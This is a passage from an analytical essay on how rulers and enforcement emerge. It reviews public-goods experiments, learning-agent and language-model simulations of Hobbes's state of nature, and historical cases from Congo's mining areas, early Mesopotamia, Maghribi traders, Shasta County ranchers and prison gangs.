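Poor information can also make an enforcer less attractive. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015), people could move between groups with different kinds of punishment, including one with a central authority. The theory predicted that they would choose the authority unless contributions were very hard to see. In the experiment, the authority's success also depended on whether it spared people antisocial punishment, the punishment of those who contribute.

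*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found in 2016 that, in groups with unreliable information, giving one person the power to punish can end antisocial punishment without increasing cooperation. An enforcer who knows no more than anyone else may stop feuds but still be unable to tell who cheated.

### How people respond to those in power

An enforcer's authority may depend on how the enforcer was chosen. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a game with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda (sample figures from F1000's *Legitimate authority?*). A monitor could punish people who contributed too little. The farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one the researchers had picked at random.

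Elections therefore seem to have an effect that lotteries don't, which counts against choosing the sovereign by lot. But these farmers already belonged to organisations, and would have known more about many of the candidates than people in the state of nature know about a stranger.

How an enforcer is paid also affects cooperation. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. This is a difficulty for theories in which the ruler enforces the rules for profit, such as the model by Anderlini and colleagues, where the ruler punishes robbers to take their loot. Such a ruler has a reason to punish, but people may see the punishment as another robbery and be no more willing to cooperate.

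Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied whether people can restrain a ruler who abuses power, using a game that resembles Weingast's model. A leader can take money from two people, who can stop the leader only by acting together. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that leaders took money less often when the game was repeated, and that it made no difference whether players knew which round was the last. That fits the theory, because the game has several equilibria even when played once.

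### What the laboratory supplies

In all these groups, the experimenter already acted as an enforcer. When a student gave away power in the experiment by Gross and colleagues, the computer made the recipient's punishments stronger. Nobody had to help seize the fine, and nobody could refuse to pay it. A powerful member also couldn't keep power that the others had withdrawn. The experiment shows that people will often hand over power when the transfer works automatically, but the question in Hobbes's circle is how the transfer could work without an enforcer already in place.

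The same goes for Traulsen and colleagues' police, who couldn't take bribes, and for Cason and Mui's leader, who always backed down if both players challenged. An experimenter could let players ignore a fine, but would then have to decide what the others could do about it, and the computer would enforce that rule too. The stakes are also low. Participants in the experiment by Gross and colleagues earned €21 on average, and nobody risked being killed.

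Participants have also lived under governments all their lives. Traulsen and colleagues called their fund "police" because people could easily relate it to real life. The name makes the instructions easier to follow, but it could also lead people to do what they know societies do instead of working out what would benefit them in this game.

### Programs that learn to obey

Learning programs have no such experience unless somebody gives it to them. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn high rewards. Four programs moved around a grid of 16 squares. Each earned a point per turn for every square it held, gained 10 points for invading another's square and lost 25 when another program invaded one of its own. Ordinary learning programs kept invading each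 other throughout 250,000 steps.

Long then let the programs vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If more than half voted in favour, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote, and each received a bonus of at least 10 points. If the vote failed, those who had voted for it lost 10 points. With this vote in place, invasions fell to zero.

This result is unsurprising. A successful vote made invasion impossible until the next vote, so the majority's choice needed no enforcement. The sovereign was a rule in the code that had no interests of its own and needed no guards, and its bonuses weren't taken from anyone. A human ruler who paid four subjects 10 each would first have to take 40 from somebody. Long also let each program learn from the others' experience as if it were its own. The ordinary programs could receive the same bonuses, but Long's code didn't let them learn from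 those bonuses. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from having a sovereign.

### Language models in a state of nature

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran nine agents on GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and can explain their choices in words. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate. The agents could see what everyone owned and remembered the last 30 events that involved them.

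The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it from others. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, the agents behaved very differently once they had a common ruler:

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
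| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade | 13% | 23% |

Much of this follows from the rules. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Eight submissions were enough to leave a single ruler, and this was bound to happen eventually as long as independent agents sometimes gave in. Submission is not permanent in Hobbes's problem, where subjects have to keep obeying every day.

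The fall in robbery is also partly built into the experiment's design. The instructions told agents that they could rob anyone who wasn't a subordinate, and after everyone had submitted, only the ruler wasn't one. Subordinates couldn't act against the ruler or resist when the ruler took their property. The instructions also said that the ruler would punish offenders, so the agents didn't have to find out whether it could punish them.

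### Did the agents work it out or repeat a story?

GPT-3.5 had almost certainly learned about Hobbes from its training text. An agent that submits to a ruler might be reasoning about its interests, continuing a familiar story or following its instructions. The instructions in *Artificial Leviathan* mention glory, violent death and a commonwealth. They also tell a victim to resist unless it has already lost to the same robber many times, which comes close to a script for when to submit. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review, nevertheless says that the simulation closely matches Hobbes's original vision and shows agents cooperating without a social script.

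Dai and colleagues' results count somewhat against the idea that the model was reciting Hobbes. When they limited the model to its most likely replies, the agents only robbed and resisted. If the model's strongest tendency had been to complete Hobbes's story, those replies should have led to a ruler more quickly. But Dai and colleagues had written the instructions so that the most likely choice would also be the most rational one. On that reading, more rational agents were less likely to create a sovereign, which is some evidence against Hobbes's argument.

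Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to reach a common ruler. The instructions told agents to submit only after repeated losses, so those that forgot their losses had little reason to submit.

More recent work still has this problem. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general simulator of societies, has a social contract scenario whose design refers to Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. Because the scenario includes government agents from the start, it can be used to compare theories of government but not to show a government emerging.

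*Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where nobody had set up a hierarchy in advance. It counted 99,952 mentions of governance and reports that the agents developed institutions within three to five days, but it leaves open whether they shared beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training data. Talking about government is also much easier than establishing one, because an agent can write a constitution in seconds, but it matters only if it changes what other agents do.

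Emergence World comes closer to testing behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes it as a simulated town where agents live for weeks of simulated time. They can vote and make laws, but also steal, hit each other and burn down buildings. Nothing outside their shared rules makes them comply. The outcome varied with the language model that ran the agents:

| Model | Agents left, out of 10 | What happened |
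|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0 | Extreme violence; all lost within four days |
| Gemini | 10 | Extreme violence, with property destroyed towards the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little violence |
| A mixture of models | 3 | – |

The GPT-5-mini agents were fairly peaceful but still died out, while the Gemini agents fought and survived. If the agents had been responding only to the town's incentives, changing the model should have mattered less. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about self-interested agents in general.

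A better test would change the incentives but keep the same model. Researchers could describe the *Artificial Leviathan* game without Hobbes's vocabulary, let subordinates leave, and have the ruler take everything they produce. Agents that reason about their interests should refuse to submit, or leave soon after submitting. If they still gathered under one ruler, they would probably be repeating a story. Dai and colleagues varied the agents' temperament, memory and numbers, but kept submission permanent throughout.

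## What does history show about order before and without states?

In laboratory experiments, a computer collects every fine and participants can't destroy each other's property. Real warlords, traders, ranchers and prisoners have more at stake, and some of them make their own rules. But there is nearly always a state somewhere in the background. People who seem to manage without a ruler may be relying on a distant court or police force, and a new ruler may have borrowed soldiers and methods from an older state. Written records also tend to start late, because rulers keep most of them, so they may show an enforcer at work but not how it emerged.

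### Warlords and minerals in eastern Congo

Olson's bandit stops roaming when he can collect a regular share of what people produce. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) tests this idea in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government has lost control of large areas to armed groups since the 1990s.

Miners there dig for gold and for coltan, an ore used in electronics. Porters carry coltan from the mine in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so a few men with a roadblock can tax it. A gold miner finds ten grams on a good day and can hide the gold, if necessary by swallowing it.

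The prices of both minerals jumped for reasons that had little to do with Congo. In 2000, the coming launch of Sony's PlayStation 2 raised the price of a kilogram of coltan from $90 to $590, but the price crashed around Christmas. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money. To find out how armed groups responded, surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. They worked with elders and people from the mining trade to reconstruct what had happened in the villages and at their 411 mines each year from 1995.

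The table shows how much doubling the US price changed the chance of each event in a given year, in percentage points. The study's estimates are for a rise of one in the logarithm of the price, so the table multiplies them by 0.69. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the village or its mines | 14* | −4 |
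| An armed group controls the mine | 5* | 3 |
| An armed group taxes output leaving the mine | 4* | −3 |
| An armed group controls the village | 3 | 8* |
| An armed group provides security in the village | 1 | 10* |

Armed groups settled where they could collect taxes. When coltan became valuable, they took over mines and taxed the ore as it left, mostly near airstrips from which traders could fly it to market. When gold became valuable, they moved into the villages where miners' families spent the earnings and taxed the food markets there.

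The coltan boom also brought a lot of fighting. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. This fighting is closer to Hirshleifer's warring clans than to Nozick's protection agencies, since villagers got protection from whoever won.

Whether households gained from having an armed ruler depended on who ruled. Sánchez de la Sierra combines household savings (measured by cattle), weddings and new arrivals into an index of welfare. Compared with having no armed ruler, the index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army. Rule by groups from outside the area made no clear difference.

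Armed groups may choose places that are doing well, so the study also uses the withdrawal of many groups after a 2003 peace agreement. By this method, militia rule raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations. But only one of the index's three parts, the number of new arrivals, clearly rose, and it also rose under outside groups. In a civil war, people may move to a warlord's village because the next village has no protection.

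Olson's argument also requires the ruler to expect to stay. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues study Congolese villages that armed groups taxed and protected. An international military operation then made regular taxation permanently impossible. The groups were still there, but they no longer had a reason to leave anything behind, so they turned to violent plunder.

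All these groups already had weapons and commanders. One of them, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held censuses, issued tax tokens like those of the Belgian colony, and set its business tax to compete with the Congolese government's rate. About a quarter of the armed rulers in the villages Sánchez de la Sierra surveyed came from the national army and ran protection rackets on the side. These groups therefore had states to copy and to draw soldiers from. The evidence helps explain why an organised group would settle down and govern, but not how a commander first gets a few hundred men to obey him.

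### Crops that a ruler can seize

Grain and root crops differ much as coltan and gold do. Suppose a family grows 104 sacks of food a year. If the food is wheat, it is all in the barn after the harvest, and a tax collector who comes once can take a quarter, or 26 sacks. If it is cassava, the family can leave the roots in the ground and dig up two sacks a week, so the collector finds two sacks. He could dig up the rest himself, but cassava is heavy and rots soon after it is dug up.

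Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The origin of the state* that this difference explains where hierarchies arose. Using several data sets that cover thousands of years, they find that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm. They find no similar effect of productive land, contrary to the usual theory that farming made land more productive and so created a surplus that could feed an elite.

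An existing ruler might order people to grow grain, in which case hierarchy would lead to cereals rather than the reverse. Mayshar and colleagues therefore look at how well the land suits cereals compared with tubers, which a ruler doesn't choose. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar says that hierarchy was more likely where cereals had a greater advantage, and calls good land for tubers "a curse of plenty" because it prevented states from emerging. It may not have been a curse for the farmers, who do better in Konrad and Skaperdas's model when a ruler can't easily take their crops. We also can't tell from a measure of hierarchy how well people lived under it.

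The finding partly supports the model by Anderlini and colleagues, in which the strongest agent robs robbers because their loot is easy to carry off. Stored grain does seem to attract people who take it. But honest farmers store grain too, and the model depends on robbers being easier targets than farmers, which comparing wheat with cassava can't test.

### When the river moved away

Some of the world's first states formed in southern Iraq. The people there had no older states to copy, so this is probably the best of these cases for studying how government began. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, find evidence there against the view that the first governments appeared on the best land because rulers could take the most from it.

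Broadstreet's *The origins of government and the state*, a summary by one of the researchers, explains that the Euphrates and Tigris have moved to their present courses in six sudden shifts since 5000 BCE. Households beside a river could each water their own fields, but after the river moved away they needed a canal, which many households had to dig and maintain together.

Suppose ten households each produce 10 a year with river water and 2 without it. If the river moves away, a canal costing 30 a year would bring each household back to 10. The canal adds nothing before the river moves. Afterwards it adds 80, for a net gain of 50, so the households have a reason to want a government that can organise the work. A bandit who takes half the harvest has the opposite incentives, because he can get 50 a year before the river moves and only 10 afterwards.

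Allen and colleagues find in archaeological records that when a river moved away from an area, states formed, and people built canals and paid tribute. They conclude that the first governments coordinated work among extended households.

Olson's bandit could also explain the canals and tribute, because he pays for improvements that raise his income. In the example, he would build the canal himself, since half of 100, minus the cost of 30, leaves him with 20 instead of 10. But he could have had 50 before the river moved, so it is hard to see why he would settle only after it did. The timing is therefore the strongest evidence that people's need for a government mattered.

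This conflicts with the idea that governments begin wherever there is most to seize. It conflicts less with the evidence on cereals, because Mayshar and colleagues compare societies that grew different crops, whereas cereals were the staple throughout southern Iraq. Grain may have made a state possible there, and the need for canals may have determined where in the region it formed.

A canal also reduces the free riding that makes voluntary enforcement difficult. Taylor's night watch protects even families that don't contribute, but whoever controls a canal gate can cut off a household that hasn't done its share of the digging. They can also charge far more than the water costs, so people could soon have been unable to escape a government they had wanted at first. We can't tell from a canal's remains whether the people who dug it had a choice.

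### Did the Maghribi traders need courts?

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, are a famous example of people who supposedly managed without a public enforcer. A merchant would send goods to an agent in another port, who could keep the profit and report a loss. The economist Avner Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members all refused to hire an agent who had cheated one of them, much like the boycott in Vanderschraaf's Covenant Game.

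Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call this account untenable. They argue that none of the examples cited shows such a coalition existed, and that the traders went to court to enforce agreements with agents in long-distance trade. They accept that some traders had networks of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally.

Greif had already answered an earlier version of Edwards and Ogilvie's criticism in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). After a quantitative analysis of the surviving documents, Greif concluded that the law had only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and that Edwards and Ogilvie kept citing legal actions unrelated to trade.

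Counting documents can settle only part of this dispute, because people rarely need to carry out a threat that works. Suppose 1 agent in 100 cheats, each boycott produces one letter about it, and 1 letter in 20 survives. On average, only half a letter about a boycott would survive from a thousand agreements, so a shortage of boycotts in the letters is weak evidence against Greif's view. An effective court would also hear few cases, so a shortage of lawsuits is only weak evidence for it.

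But both sides agree that courts existed. Even if Greif is right, the traders' case shows only that reputation can provide most of the enforcement when a court is available but inconvenient. Boycotting dishonest agents wouldn't have protected anyone from pirates, so the traders would still have needed some other protection. And a boycott that an established group of merchants already expects doesn't show how strangers would start one.

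### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Informal enforcement is easier to study when the people involved can be interviewed. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) reports on 73 interviews with landowners, officials, lawyers and others in Shasta County, northern California, about cattle that strayed onto neighbours' land.

The law there differed from place to place. In "closed range", the owner of the cattle was liable for any damage they did. In "open range", the owner usually wasn't, unless the animals had broken through a proper fence. Ellickson found that people settled their disputes the same way in both areas, which suggests they weren't relying on the law. Nearly everyone thought owners should control their animals, whichever rule applied.

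Neighbours put up with small losses because they dealt with each other in many other ways. They shared water, repaired fences and staffed the volunteer fire department. They also kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down compensation, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. In most years, nobody in the county sued over damage by stray livestock.

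When an owner let cattle stray repeatedly, the victims started with gossip. If that failed, they might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. This is roughly what repeated-game theory predicts for people who expect to be neighbours for decades. Second-order free riding wasn't much of a problem, because victims wanted to get even and could punish the owner themselves.

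These methods failed against a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis had lived in the county for about ten years and didn't care what the neighbours thought. They gossiped about him and complained to the cattlemen's association, without effect. One neighbour finally sued, and Ellis's insurer paid $300 in damages and $100 towards the legal fees.

So the residents did have a state to fall back on. Ranchers asked officials for help when rustlers stole their animals, and the county's elected supervisors could threaten to change the law in an area where cattle kept straying. Officials also tolerated some private punishment. Killing a trespassing animal was a crime, but when one rancher told a senior law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a neighbour's bull, the official promised to ignore it. Officials would presumably have reacted differently if the rancher had wanted to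 shoot the neighbour. Without that limit, a dead cow could have started the kind of feud that Barrett describes, in which each family thinks it is punishing the other's crime.

The ranchers may not have been especially self-interested either. One said that a cattleman was "morally obligated to fence" to protect a neighbour's crops, even in open range. Karsten, who studies British settler societies from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, considers Ellickson's model flawed and notes that it relies on rational calculation. If ranchers fenced because they thought it was right, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what purely selfish people would do. Their norm was also well established when Ellickson arrived. The landowners he interviewed had probably lived there longer than average, which may make the system look more reliable than it was.

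### From a prisoners' code to gangs

Prisoners have less reason to trust each other than ranchers do, and they can't move away or ask a guard to collect a drug debt. In *Covenants without the Sword?*, Skarbek (2016) compares prisons in several countries to find out when prisoners create their own government and what form it takes.

Prisoners in California's men's prisons once kept order informally, judging one another by reputation and shunning those who broke the rules. As the prisons filled up and their populations became more diverse, ethnically segregated gangs took over. Skarbek argues that reputation stops working when there are too many people to keep track of. A prisoner among 5,000 others can't learn how each one behaves. But if everyone belongs to one of ten gangs, and each gang answers for its members' debts, he needs to know only ten reputations. Each gang then has a reason to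 discipline its members, because the other gangs will hold it responsible for them.

This arrangement requires clear membership. Gangs make membership permanent so that nobody can escape a debt by switching sides. Dividing by race makes it easier for strangers to tell who belongs to which gang.

The growth in numbers came with other changes, including greater diversity, so California's history alone can't show that size was the cause. Skarbek also looks at women's prisons and at men's prisons in England, which hold fewer people and still rely on reputation. Asterisk's interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs* adds South Carolina, whose much smaller prison system has no dominant gangs. These comparisons make the explanation more plausible, but the prisons differ in many ways besides size, and Skarbek accepts that comparing them can't identify causes as an experiment could.

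How well officials govern also matters. Prisons in Norway, Denmark and Sweden hold fewer than 100 people on average and have about as many staff as prisoners, and the prisoners do little governing of their own. In Brazil's prisons, one of which had five officers for 4,200 prisoners, the prisoners generally do much of the governing. The Scandinavian prisons are both small and well staffed, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

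Two South American cases look like Hobbes's two ways of creating a sovereign. In Bolivia's San Pedro prison, guards stop about 1,500 prisoners from leaving and do almost nothing else. The prisoners elect representatives for each of eight housing sections. Candidates must have lived there for at least six months, have no debts, and own a cell without a mortgage. Prisoners buy and sell cells with written titles, so an owner who helps govern a section well can expect a higher price for his cell. This gives him a private reason to do work that benefits everyone.

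São Paulo's prisons are closer to a commonwealth by acquisition. A gang called Primeiro Comando da Capital consolidated its power over the prisons in 2006, and killings then fell substantially. The gang stopped prisoners from carrying knives and set up courts to hear their disputes. As in Hirshleifer's account of anarchy, the violence came largely from the struggle for control and fell when one side won.

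Unlike the studies of the Maghribi traders and the ranchers, the research on California and São Paulo follows a change from one form of order to another. But that change happened entirely inside state prisons, where the state decides who enters, prevents anyone from leaving, and keeps outside armies away. A gang can therefore rule a prison without being able to defend a territory.

By jailing drug dealers, the state can even extend a prison gang's power to the streets. In *Governance and Prison Gangs*, Skarbek explains that the Mexican Mafia can extort dealers on the streets of Los Angeles because it has so much control over people in jail. A dealer who might end up there has good reason to pay in advance. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of going to jail each year, and would give $10,000 to avoid what the gang does to people who haven't paid. He will then pay up to $3,000 a year while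 free. If the police arrested half as many dealers, the most the gang could charge him would fall to $1,500.
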